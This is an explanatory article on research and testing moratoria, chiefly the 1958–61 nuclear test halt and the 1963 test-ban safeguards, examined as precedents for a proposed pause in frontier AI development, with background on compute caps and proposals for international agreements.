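# Research and testing moratoria in biology and nuclear weapons as precedents for an AI pause

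## What a moratorium is, and what an AI pause would stop

A moratorium, or pause, is a temporary halt to a specific activity, meant to last until a set date or until a stated condition is met. Since the 1950s, governments and scientists have called several over work they thought dangerous. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 until 1961. In 1974 and 1975, molecular biologists held off on certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. From 2014 to 2017, the US government withheld new funding for some research on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Since 2015, several groups of scientists have asked for a halt to pregnancies begun with gene-edited embryos.

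Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite these episodes as precedents for a pause in AI development. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called for such a pause in a March 2023 open letter, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. How well the precedents apply depends on what stopped in each episode and what would have to stop in AI.

### Moratorium, ban, treaty and funding pause

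Unlike a moratorium, a ban is a prohibition with no planned end. The intended duration of either is a poor guide to how long it lasts. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited US and Soviet missile defences, was meant to be of unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

A treaty is a legal agreement between states. It can establish a ban or a moratorium, but a moratorium does not require a treaty. The test halt of 1958 relied on separate declarations by each government, whereas the states that banned most nuclear tests in 1963 did so by treaty. A treaty adds an agreed text and rules for leaving. International law generally does not let a state withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, so negotiators usually include one. The missile defence treaty allowed withdrawal after "extraordinary events" that jeopardised a party's supreme interests, and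 several other arms agreements have similar wording.

A funding pause is narrower. It stops public money for an activity, but the activity remains legal for anyone with private or foreign funding. The funder doesn't need police or inspectors to enforce the pause, because it only has to withhold grants.

A moratorium, whatever its legal form, needs a rule for when the paused activity may restart. The simplest rule is a fixed date. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares dates with conditions for a possible AI agreement. Nobody can dispute whether a date has come, but a date is unrelated to whether the danger has passed, and developers who felt sure the pause would expire could spend it preparing for a bigger effort afterwards. A condition such as "once researchers know how to control these systems" addresses the reason for the halt, but the parties may disagree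 about whether it has been met, and those with money at stake would try to meet its wording but not its purpose. Someone who wanted the halt to continue could also keep a condition from being met, for instance by causing accidents whose absence would count as evidence of safety.

Past agreements offer limited help with drafting such conditions. Finke surveyed the exit terms of major arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria that would void the whole treaty. The exit terms mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave early. Finke proposes combining a date with a condition. The agreement would run for five years while a new organisation drafted the terms for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on those terms, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

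A moratorium can be close to a ban in practice when the condition for lifting it is very hard to meet. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, propose a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI until the field is justifiably confident that work can resume without catastrophe. They think this could take decades. Their proposal is a moratorium by definition, but a company with a half-built model would find it hard to distinguish from a ban.

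### What stopped in the earlier cases

A nuclear test is the detonation of a nuclear device to find out whether a design works, how powerful it is or what it does to its surroundings. Its yield is the energy it releases, measured in kilotons (thousands of tons) or megatons (millions of tons) of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of roughly 15 kilotons. Fallout is the radioactive debris that an explosion throws into the air and that later settles, some nearby within hours and some across the world over months or years. A test deep underground traps most of its debris and also leaves distant observers with mainly the ground tremor as evidence. The smaller the yield, the harder it is to distinguish that tremor from earthquakes and other background noise.

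Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. In the classic procedure, a researcher cuts DNA with enzymes that recognise particular sequences, joins a fragment to a small ring of bacterial DNA and puts the ring into a bacterium, which copies the fragment as it multiplies. In the early 1970s nobody knew whether a common gut bacterium carrying, say, a gene from a tumour virus could escape the laboratory and spread among people. Biologists responded partly by setting containment levels, which are sets of laboratory precautions that get stricter as the estimated hazard of an experiment rises.

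Biologists use "gain of function" for any change that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, and much of the research involving such changes is harmless. In the debate over pauses, "gain-of-function research" usually means work that researchers expect to make a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful. They may alter its genes directly, or pass it through a series of animals and let the variants that spread best take over. Supporters want to learn which mutations to watch for in nature, while critics fear that the work could lead to an accident or show someone else how to make a dangerous pathogen.

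Heritable germline editing means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos used to start a pregnancy, so that descendants inherit the change. Using the same tools to edit a patient's blood cells is not heritable editing, because the patient's children do not inherit the change. Nor is editing an embryo that never leaves the laboratory. A moratorium on heritable editing therefore has to stop the pregnancy and the steps that lead to it, but the editing technique can stay in use.

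### A frontier training run

The AI models at issue are very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training is the computation that sets them. A frontier training run produces or substantially improves one of the most capable models. In the first stage, pre-training, the model processes an enormous body of text and other data, and the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) describes this as the longest and most expensive stage, when a model develops its basic abilities. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks such as writing a program or solving a problem, an automatic checker or another model scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely.

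Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, stated in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb for pre-training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Reinforcement learning adds to the total.

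Developers can estimate C before a run begins, which makes it a natural quantity for a law to limit. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) sets out a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide rule against training runs above a critical amount of compute. Such a cap is easier to check than a model's abilities, but Finke points out that it would not by itself pause progress, even if it were set below what companies commonly use, because better data and algorithms would still improve the models allowed under it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty plan, uses the same reasoning that if only computing power or only algorithms are limited, capabilities can still grow through the other. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary consumer computers would eventually be enough for dangerous work, and monitoring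 data centres would no longer suffice.

Training is also only one use of the chips. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economist's model of a pause between rival countries, divides a developer's computing capacity into three shares that add up to one: inference, which is the running of finished models for customers; capability research, which makes models stronger; and safety research. A pause in Gan's sense sets the capability share to zero and lets the others continue. The danger at any moment is

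λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

Here F is the capability of the best model, Ḟ is how fast it is rising, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term in the brackets is the hazard of using models that capable, and the second is the hazard of developing stronger ones. A pause makes Ḟ zero, which removes the second term, but the first remains and shrinks only as S grows.

Chips also keep accumulating during a pause, so a country that secretly restarts later can catch up faster. In Gan's baseline, computing capacity doubles every six months. A country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if it cheated at the start of the pause, but 5.74 months if it cheated two years in. The inputs are assumptions chosen to illustrate a scenario, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the trend follows from the growth in chips.

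### What people mean by an AI pause

The smallest version of a pause is a company halting its own training runs, as Anthropic did in late 2026 when it delayed pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks. Even here, the terms are unclear. In the essay announcing the delay, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "stopping or pausing AI development" infeasible and undesirable, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He wants capabilities to advance more slowly, which he calls pacing. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed for deliberate pacing, and they did not request a halt either.

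A national pause would bind every developer in one country. According to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, Amodei has asked for the US government to have the power to temporarily halt the development of advanced systems. He has also asked for a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a new model to help train its successor. He has also suggested checkpoints, which NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* contrasts with an open-ended pause. A model that reached a defined level of capability could not advance further until its developer produced evidence of specific safety properties. Because this halt would depend on evidence rather than a fixed waiting period, a developer that had its evidence ready might face almost no delay.

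Other proposals involve agreements between countries. Gan's model tests a scenario by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 with AI at the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Inspectors would count chips, and training would take place only in data centres they audit. A group of university researchers has proposed building the halt into the hardware instead. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that for perhaps ten years manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make chips that can only run existing models.

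Barnett and Scher propose the broadest halt, which would be global and might cover pre-training, later training and deployment (the release and use of models). It could begin with a pause of months or years in the United States alone, if the American lead were large enough, while diplomats worked on a longer one. Whether deployment has to stop depends on when the halt begins. The 2025 draft agreement concentrates on training because it assumes the halt will begin before anyone has built a dangerous system. Once such a system exists, running it could cause the harm, and halting training would not prevent that.

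### Questions to put to each case

With so much variation in what "pause" covers, a comparison needs the same facts about every episode.

- Who agreed? A government, a group of scientists and a funding agency can each call a halt, and each has different means of making it stick.
- What stopped? The name of a moratorium is often broader than its object.
- Whom did it bind? Anyone left out can carry on, and the halt may lead to displacement: the paused work goes ahead in another country or in the hands of an actor whom the pause does not bind.
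- How did anyone check compliance? Instruments, inspectors, grant conditions and the opinion of colleagues catch different kinds of cheating.
- How long did it hold? The answer runs from the day work actually stopped to the first breach or the formal end, whichever came sooner.
- How did it end? A date may have arrived, the parties may have met their condition, or one of them may simply have gone back to work.
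- What replaced it? A treaty, a set of safety rules and a return to business as usual are very different successes, if they are successes at all.

### What a handful of cases can show

The halts that people remember are a biased sample. Histories include a halt because it was dramatic, involved famous people, or led to a treaty or a set of rules. Proposals that nobody took up leave little trace, as do laboratory directors' private decisions not to run an experiment. The success rate among famous cases is therefore not a usable estimate of how often moratoria work.

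If halts are easier to agree on when the parties give up little, the bias in a list of past agreements will also make the next halt look easier than it is. Barnett and Scher concede that their proposed halt has no perfect historical analogy. They note that the comparable cases often involved technologies with modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be very useful, economically and militarily, well before development would have to stop.

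Scholars who use nuclear history have met the same problem. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear record. It relays warnings from some of them that history supplies no direct counterfactuals, that a single case is a sample of one, and that the surviving record may be skewed. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendation for AI, so the review cannot show how many people examined the nuclear record and found nothing to recommend. She still finds the comparison worthwhile, partly because it is also useful to learn where the two fields differ, such as when a nuclear arrangement could not work for software.

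It is harder to tell whether a moratorium caused the restraint. Suppose a government has just finished a long series of weapons tests and needs a year to study the results and build new devices. It could announce a one-year moratorium and keep to it without giving up any tests. The effect of a pause is the amount of activity that would have taken place without it minus the amount that did. The historical record contains only the second number, so zero tests during a moratorium could mean a large effect or none. Alarm about a danger can also lead people both to announce a moratorium and to hold back, in which case they might have held back without the announcement. But a pause's effect can be underestimated too, since one that collapsed after a year may have delayed work that would otherwise have gone ahead at once.

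Some evidence narrows the range. Schedules and budgets from before a halt can show that somebody had planned work and then postponed it. A similar laboratory or country outside the agreement gives a rough idea of what the participants would have done without it. A burst of activity right after a halt ends suggests that the halt had been holding work back, although parties who expected it to end may have saved up work.

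## The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons at the start of November 1958, and the halt lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. Each government had declared that it would not test while diplomats in Geneva negotiated a permanent ban. The negotiations stalled over whether secret underground tests could be detected.

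### Fallout and public pressure

Public opposition to testing grew sharply after 1 March 1954, when the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The testers expected a yield of 8 megatons and got 15. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, put the area of fallout at about 7,000 square miles. The debris endangered islanders and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon, one of whose crew later died. Radioactive rain also fell on Japan.

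The three nuclear powers carried out 231 atmospheric tests between 1953 and 1958. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the US agency in charge of nuclear weapons development, denied that atmospheric tests harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised doubts about radioactive strontium in food. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that US health agencies tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 American deaths.

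The Soviet Union had called for a test ban since 1955 while testing as much as before. At disarmament talks in London in June 1957, it made two concessions, accepting control posts on its own territory and a temporary suspension of two or three years. The Western powers offered a suspension of up to two years, but they made a lasting halt conditional on an end to the production of bomb material, which would have required far more inspection. The talks broke down that autumn.

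### How the halt came about

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet government announced a unilateral halt to its nuclear tests and called on the United States and Britain to follow, reserving the right to resume if they did not. The Soviet Union had just finished an intense series of tests and the United States was about to begin one, so the Soviet Union gave up little in the short run by stopping. President Eisenhower complained about the timing to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, and went ahead with the American series. He also told the AEC to add tests to the series because he thought he might announce a pause afterwards.

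His government disagreed about who would gain from a halt. A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe reported in March 1958 that the United States should be ahead in nearly all weight classes of weapon by the end of the year, which suggested that a freeze would preserve the American lead. The Defense Department and the AEC replied that a halt would force the country to abandon promising programmes. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, worried more about allies and world opinion. It is less clear why the Soviet Union proposed a freeze while it was behind. State Department analysts guessed that Soviet leaders saw a test ban as a way to keep other countries from getting the bomb while giving up little themselves.

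Eisenhower postponed the choice by proposing that scientists first work out whether a ban could be monitored. Their conference finished on 21 August 1958 with an agreed report. The next day he offered to suspend US tests for one year from the start of negotiations on 31 October, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The United States would then renew the suspension year by year if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making satisfactory progress. The one-year limit was partly a concession to the AEC and the Defense Department, which wanted to keep testing until a treaty was in force. Britain issued a similar statement.

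Khrushchev accepted the date but rejected the conditions. In an interview with *Pravda* on 29 August, he called a one-year pause meaningless because preparing the next series took a year anyway. Jacobson and Stein consider that estimate correct for a series as large as those the West ran in 1958. The governments argued through September and October about whether they were meeting to end tests permanently or to suspend them, and never settled the matter. The moratorium therefore had no common text, and nobody had defined a test, provided for inspection or required notice before resuming.

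All three powers used the remaining weeks to test. The Americans added shots to their programme, an effort nicknamed "Operation Deadline", and fired the last one shortly before midnight on 30 October. Of the 174 tests the United States had announced since 1945, 66 took place in 1958. The Soviet Union said that Western testing had released it from its March promise and resumed testing on 30 September. Jacobson and Stein count 14 Soviet explosions by 25 October, half of them in the megaton range, whereas McDonnell's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) counts 17 in September and October. Two more Soviet tests followed on 1 and 3 November, after the halt was supposed to have begun. Eisenhower overlooked them, hoping that the Soviets would now stop. He thought that in the rush there had been "more testing than thinking".

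### The system that the Geneva experts designed

The scientists who met in Geneva in July and August 1958 had to determine how a control organisation could detect violations. An explosion in the air can be detected by its pressure wave, radio pulse and radioactive debris. An explosion deep underground produces mainly seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce.

The Western scientists trusted the "first motion" method. An explosion pushes the ground outward on all sides, so the first movement at every seismograph should be a push. An earthquake is a slip along a fault, which pushes the ground in some directions and pulls it in others. If stations record a clear initial pull, the event was an earthquake. But a weak first movement disappears in the ground's constant background noise, so the weaker the event, the closer the stations have to be.

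The experts had to extrapolate how close together the control posts needed to be, because they had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier, fired in September 1957. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 posts around the world. By Western estimates, that network would identify 5 percent of 1-kiloton underground explosions, 50 percent of 5-kiloton explosions and 90 percent of 20-kiloton explosions. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of 1-kiloton explosions would take about 650 posts. The Soviet side made clear it would not accept that many.

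Sir William Penney of Britain then presented a compromise with about 170 posts on land and several ships, and both delegations agreed on it on 11 August. The network would have a good chance of detecting explosions in the air down to 1 kiloton. The experts estimated that it could also identify as natural about 90 percent of continental earthquakes whose signals were as strong as those of a 5-kiloton underground explosion. Writers often misstate this as a 90 percent chance of detecting a 5-kiloton test. About 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would remain unidentified, and the control organisation could send teams to inspect the sites.

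The threshold was a political choice that the scientists had made largely by themselves. James Fisk, who headed the Western panel, asked Washington whether the compromise carried an acceptable risk but got no answer. The experts also left open who would staff the posts and who would decide when to send a team. They recommended no equipment for detecting tests at very high altitudes because they had no data.

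### New data and the big hole

The agreed figures lasted less than five months. In October 1958, during the last rush of tests, the United States had fired two underground shots large enough to be useful to seismologists, Logan at 5 kilotons and Blanca at 19. Their signals were weaker than the experts had expected from Rainier. American seismologists lowered the estimate of Rainier's magnitude from 4.25 to 4.06. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic and weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, this small change meant that an explosion of a given yield would resemble about twice as many earthquakes as previously estimated.

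First motion was also harder to read than the scientists had assumed. They had thought it needed to be twice as strong as the background noise, and now thought it had to be three times as strong. Together the two corrections raised the number of unexplained events equivalent to 5 kilotons or more from 20–100 a year to 200–1,000. With the network unchanged, the threshold for reliable identification rose from about 5 kilotons to about 20.

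The American delegation presented these findings in Geneva on 5 January 1959 but did not propose what to do about them. Semyon Tsarapkin, the Soviet negotiator, refused to reopen the technical basis of the talks. He said that scientists would always find something new and that a political negotiation needed a fixed starting point. He also accused the Americans of wanting a pretext for sending ten times as many inspectors. James Wadsworth, his American counterpart, later wrote that the talks never completely recovered.

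The Soviets were right to doubt some of the American numbers. As Burr and Montford explain, the Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear programmes had badly overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union. Its work was so secret that a review found the mistake only several years later.

The second problem for the Geneva system was theoretical. Edward Teller, who directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, opposed a test ban and had asked colleagues to look for ways to cheat the system. Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, a defence research institute, found one. A bomb set off in a tightly packed hole crushes the surrounding rock and sends out a strong shock. In a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls stays low enough for the rock to spring back, and much less of the energy leaves as seismic waves, an effect called decoupling. Bethe had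 told the Geneva conference that it would not work, but he and the president's other science advisers accepted Latter's calculation when they saw it in January 1959.

Latter estimated that a cavity could weaken the signal by a factor of several hundred. In July 1959 Eisenhower's science adviser gave him an example with a factor of 200:

100 kilotons ÷ 200 = 0.5 kilotons.

A weapon more than six times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb would look like a half-kiloton explosion. To rule out such a test, inspectors would have had to visit the site of every Soviet seismic event of that size, about 1,715 a year according to the earthquake figures of the time, which were mistaken. Eisenhower concluded that it "appeared impossible to control underground tests".

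A panel under the physicist Robert Bacher found that hiding even a 10-kiloton test would take an underground cavity of about a million cubic metres, equal to a sphere some 124 metres across. Bacher doubted that building one was practical, though he put the cost at only 2 to 4 million dollars and could find no flaw in the theory. In effect, American policy had to allow for a method of cheating that nobody had tried at that scale.

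### The quarrel over inspections

A ban depended more on on-site inspection as the detection instruments came to seem weaker. The Soviet side at first wanted citizens of the host country to run each control post, with one controller from the other side, and a veto over inspections. The Western powers wanted international staff at the posts and inspections triggered automatically by technical criteria or by a majority vote.

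American officials wanted inspections partly because they did not believe that instruments alone could settle a doubtful case. Eisenhower also valued the prospect of getting "qualified observers" into a closed country, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) favoured anything that would open up Soviet society. That access gave Khrushchev a reason to refuse. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He called the inspectors spies, with some truth, since a team that could confirm a test site might also learn where the missiles were.

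In May 1959 Khrushchev proposed getting around the veto by setting a small number of inspections in advance, and from then on the negotiators argued about the number.

| When | Western position, inspections a year | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 20 | 3 |
| Spring and summer 1961 | 12 to 20 | 3 |
| Late 1961 | Inspections still required | None |
| Early 1963 | 8 to 10, with private authority to settle at 5 | 2 or 3 |

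The American figure of 20 came from a plan to inspect 20 percent of the unidentified events above magnitude 4.75 in the Soviet Union, which officials assumed would number about 100 a year. By 1962 a research programme called Vela had corrected the earthquake statistics, and Jacobson and Stein report that the likely number was only 10 to 15. Twenty percent of that is two or three, which is what the Soviets were offering. The gap over numbers, which dominated the talks, therefore came largely from an error in secret data. An agreement might still have been out of reach in 1960, because the two sides also disagreed about staffing and about how large an area a team could search, and a muffled explosion could have fallen below the magnitude limit.

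### A pledge that lapsed and a halt that continued

The first year of the moratorium was due to end on 31 October 1959. In August the United States extended its pledge to the end of December, and the Soviet Union promised not to test as long as the Western powers did not. Some officials in Washington wanted no further extension. Douglas Dillon of the State Department warned in October that if the talks continued past the new date, the Soviet Union would in practice have obtained a permanent halt to testing without controls.

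At the end of December 1959, Eisenhower announced that the moratorium would expire on the 31st and that the United States would then be free to resume testing, but would not do so for the time being. From 1 January 1960, the United States was no longer committed to refrain from testing for any fixed period, but the halt lasted another 20 months.

McDonnell shows how much the fear of blame shaped American policy. By February 1959 Dillon was telling colleagues that the Soviets would probably never accept adequate inspection, and that the United States should try to avoid being blamed for the failure of the talks. With a summit and a presidential visit to the Soviet Union planned for 1960, Vice President Nixon and other officials saw that new tests were politically impossible for the moment. The same calculation presumably restrained the Soviets. The moratorium's only enforcement was that a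 public that disliked fallout could punish whichever government resumed testing first.

During the moratorium, the United States carried out experiments in which the nuclear reaction would release less energy than a pound of TNT. Eisenhower approved the series in October 1959, and it was scheduled to start in January 1960. No seismograph in the Geneva network could have detected the experiments, which *The New York Times* reported on in 1987. It is unclear whether they were meant to check the safety and reliability of weapons or to study how well a test could be hidden. McDonnell thinks that they at least violated the spirit of the moratorium. It is impossible to say whether they broke it, because the declarations had set no lower limit on what counted as a test.

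In early 1960 the negotiators came closer to a treaty than at any other time during the halt. The United States proposed a ban on all tests except underground ones below magnitude 4.75, or roughly 20 kilotons. The Soviets accepted on condition that both sides suspend the smaller tests for four or five years while scientists improved detection. Eisenhower agreed to a shorter period and left the remaining questions, including the number of inspections, to a summit in Paris. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit collapsed.

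### The Soviet resumption

John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, wanted to try again for a treaty, but his military advisers pressed him to resume testing. One of their arguments was that the Soviets might already be testing in secret. In April 1961, American intelligence agencies judged this unlikely because exposure would have done Moscow too much political damage. The director of the CIA admitted that detecting a low-yield Soviet test would be a matter of luck.

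Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in early June and quarrelled, mainly over West Berlin. Afterwards Kennedy told congressional leaders that the question was how to leave the test-ban talks so that the Soviets would seem responsible. In July he approved preparations for tests, but no tests before 1962. A panel of scientists told him that summer there was no urgent need to test, but in early August he told the National Security Council that the country should resume testing "fairly soon".

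The Soviet government announced its own decision to resume testing at the end of August and exploded the first device on 1 September 1961. American acoustic sensors detected it almost at once, and analysts guessed its yield at 150 kilotons. On 3 September Kennedy and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, proposed a ban on atmospheric tests without international inspection. Khrushchev turned it down. The Soviets carried out their third test within days of the first, and on 30 October they exploded a 50-megaton bomb, more than three times as powerful as Bravo. The two sides carried out more than 200 tests in total in 1961 and 1962.

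Kennedy ordered underground tests when he heard about the third Soviet explosion. He had wanted the first American test to be bigger than the first Soviet one, but the AEC could not arrange a large test that quickly. Its first, on 15 September, yielded 2.6 kilotons. American atmospheric tests did not resume until April 1962.

The moratorium lasted between about 14 months and nearly three years, depending on what one counts. The Soviet Union went 1,033 days between tests, from 3 November 1958 to 1 September 1961. The United States went 1,051 days between announced tests, but its formal pledge covered only 14 months, to the end of 1959. The halt itself also lasted only about 14 months if the tiny experiments of January 1960 went ahead on schedule and count as a breach.

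The timing suggests that the Soviets had prepared for months while their diplomats were still negotiating. They fired three devices within days of announcing that they would resume testing, and a 50-megaton bomb two months later, so they must have begun preparing before the announcement. Khrushchev had said in 1958 that a series took a year to prepare, and American officials who drafted a treaty in 1962 allowed 90 to 120 days to prepare a retaliatory series. This evidence does not establish when the Soviet government decided to resume testing, and preparing to test did not break any promise it had made.

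### The dispute over its lesson

After the moratorium, American and British officials were convinced that an unverified halt had favoured the side that prepared in secret. When neutral countries suggested another in 1962, Joseph Godber, a British delegate, answered "Once bitten, twice shy." The events of September 1961 partly support his view, since the Soviets began with a planned series while the first American tests were hurried and too poorly instrumented to teach scientists much. Kennedy also took up the complaint that laboratories become less capable when a moratorium leaves them idle.

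Verification probably would not have helped. The monitoring posts discussed at Geneva were designed to detect explosions, and the Soviet government announced its explosions in advance. To detect preparations, inspectors would have had to look for drilling, assembly work and the movement of instruments, which nobody had proposed. Right after the Soviets resumed testing, Kennedy demanded a ban on preparing for tests. By August 1962 his administration had dropped this ban from its draft treaties because it had decided that being ready to test quickly was a better deterrent.

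It is also unclear how much the Soviets gained. At the end of 1961, with the main Soviet series complete, American and British experts still judged that the United States was ahead overall. They thought the Soviets could overtake it in two or three years if it did not test in the atmosphere, but it soon resumed atmospheric testing. Secrecy seems to have given the Soviets a head start of some months over an American government that was itself planning to leave the moratorium, which is a real advantage but a much smaller one than talk of a betrayal implies.

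Defenders of the moratorium point to the 1963 treaty, which banned tests everywhere except underground. The talks produced much of the material for it. Negotiators adopted four articles of a draft treaty before their first recess in December 1958, which Jacobson and Stein call unusual for East–West conferences, though they added only three more by the next recess in March 1959. The West also stopped making a test ban conditional on other disarmament. In April 1959 Eisenhower first suggested banning only atmospheric tests, which avoided the underground problem. Western governments proposed versions of this ban again in 1961 and 1962 before the Soviets accepted one. The State Department had argued in 1958 that serious talks needed a pause in testing, and it is hard to imagine the same progress if weekly tests had continued.

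The Limited Test Ban Treaty followed a period of heavy testing. Negotiations continued after the moratorium ended in September 1961, moved to a larger committee in 1962 and succeeded in the summer of 1963. Burr and Montford attribute the final agreement to alarm after the Cuban missile crisis, secret messages between the leaders and a conciliatory speech by Kennedy in June 1963. The parties also dropped the part of the ban that had required inspectors. The moratorium probably helped prepare the treaty by giving diplomats time to find out what they could not agree on, but the sequence of events does not support the claim that it led to the treaty.

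The moratorium's effect on testing is just as uncertain. The three powers added no fallout from new tests for almost three years, though France, which had never joined, began testing in 1960. The rush of tests in 1958 and the long series in 1961 and 1962 suggest that the governments brought forward or postponed many of the tests they would otherwise have carried out during the halt.

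## Safeguards for the weapons laboratories and the test bans of 1963 and 1992–96

After the moratorium of 1958–61 collapsed, the United States stopped nuclear testing in two steps. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 ended its tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. A moratorium that began in October 1992 ended its underground tests and was still in place in early October 2026. Both times, the government made promises to the laboratories that design the warheads and to the armed forces that rely on them. These promises, known in the test-ban debate as safeguards, are commitments to fund laboratories, monitoring and readiness to test, made to win support for a ban.

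### Why the laboratories and the military objected

Weapons designers learn by predicting how a device will behave and then watching it explode. Physicists with no prospect of a test may leave and take their knowledge of warheads with them. The explosives, plastics and metals in warheads also deteriorate in storage, and a laboratory that cannot explode a warhead has to find other ways to judge whether it still works. Military planners also worried that, because a test takes months to prepare, a country that let its test crews disperse would fall behind an opponent that kept its own together.

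American laboratories thought their warheads were especially vulnerable to a test ban. In *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, von Hippel (2019) describes the argument he heard while advising the government in 1993. The laboratories had refined their warheads to get the highest possible yield for the weight, and they said nobody could keep them working without tests. They argued that Russian warheads, which had lower yields for their weight, would fare better.

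President Kennedy described the disadvantages of a halt in an address of 2 March 1962, published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, in which he announced that American tests in the atmosphere would resume. He said scientists had repeatedly analysed the results of the 1958 atmospheric tests and could learn no more from them without new data. They did not know, for instance, whether a nuclear explosion high in the air would black out the radars meant to warn of an attack. The Soviet Union had also gained experience with large weapons. By Kennedy's figures, the United States had carried out 20 tests of 1 megaton or more before the moratorium. The Soviet Union had carried out 30, including 14 in the autumn of 1961, which implies 16 before the halt, so an American lead of four had become a Soviet lead of ten.

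Kennedy also rejected another moratorium during which test preparations would continue. He said top scientists would not stay focused on an experiment that might never take place, and large laboratories could not wait on stand-by for another country to break an agreement. His government had studied the option and found it "impossible of execution". In January 1963 he postponed some underground tests during talks, but said in *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (Kennedy, 1963) that he would not again accept "an indefinite moratorium".

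Kennedy was defending an unpopular decision, and he gave no figures for scientists who had left or warheads that had become doubtful. He also conceded that the Soviet tests had not by themselves given the Soviet Union nuclear superiority. Experience since 1992 has counted against his stronger claim, that laboratories cannot stay capable through a long halt, although the laboratories have had far more money and computing power than anyone offered them in 1958.

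### The four safeguards of 1963

American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 and again failed to agree on how to monitor underground tests, so they settled for a treaty that left those tests legal. The treaty needed a two-thirds majority in the US Senate, and many senators wanted to hear from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's position paper of 12 August, *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, begins with the conditions a treaty would have to meet. The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to gain, an important technical advantage that the United States could not overcome under the treaty. Successful cheating must not seriously change the military balance, and the United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay. A treaty that fell short on technology or cheating would have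 to bring compensating advantages elsewhere.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged that the 1963 treaty fell short on technology. They believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in high-yield weapons and that the United States could not catch up without tests in the atmosphere, which the treaty would ban. The United States was probably ahead in small battlefield weapons, they thought, but the Soviet Union could close that gap by testing underground. The chiefs were less worried about cheating, because they expected secret tests to bring the Soviets only minor gains, and they were satisfied with the right to withdraw on 90 days' notice.

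They supported the treaty mainly for political reasons. It might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China and slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Their most serious reservation was also political, a fear of "euphoria" in the West that would make governments less willing to pay for defence. To reduce the risks, they asked for four safeguards:

- A. A "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing" programme of underground tests.
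- B. Modern laboratories, with research that would attract and keep good scientists.
- C. The facilities and resources to resume atmospheric tests promptly if national security required it or the Soviet Union broke the treaty.
- D. Better means of detecting violations and of following Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

The safeguards addressed the complaints about staff, confidence and readiness almost point by point. Under Safeguard A, the military gave up one kind of test in return for a promise of many tests of another kind.

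In the Senate debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, a supporter of the treaty reported that all but one of the committee's witnesses thought its advantages outweighed its risks. The exception was Edward Teller, a long-standing opponent of test bans. The administration also assured the committee that it would test intensively underground, keep the laboratories strong and stay ready to test in the atmosphere.

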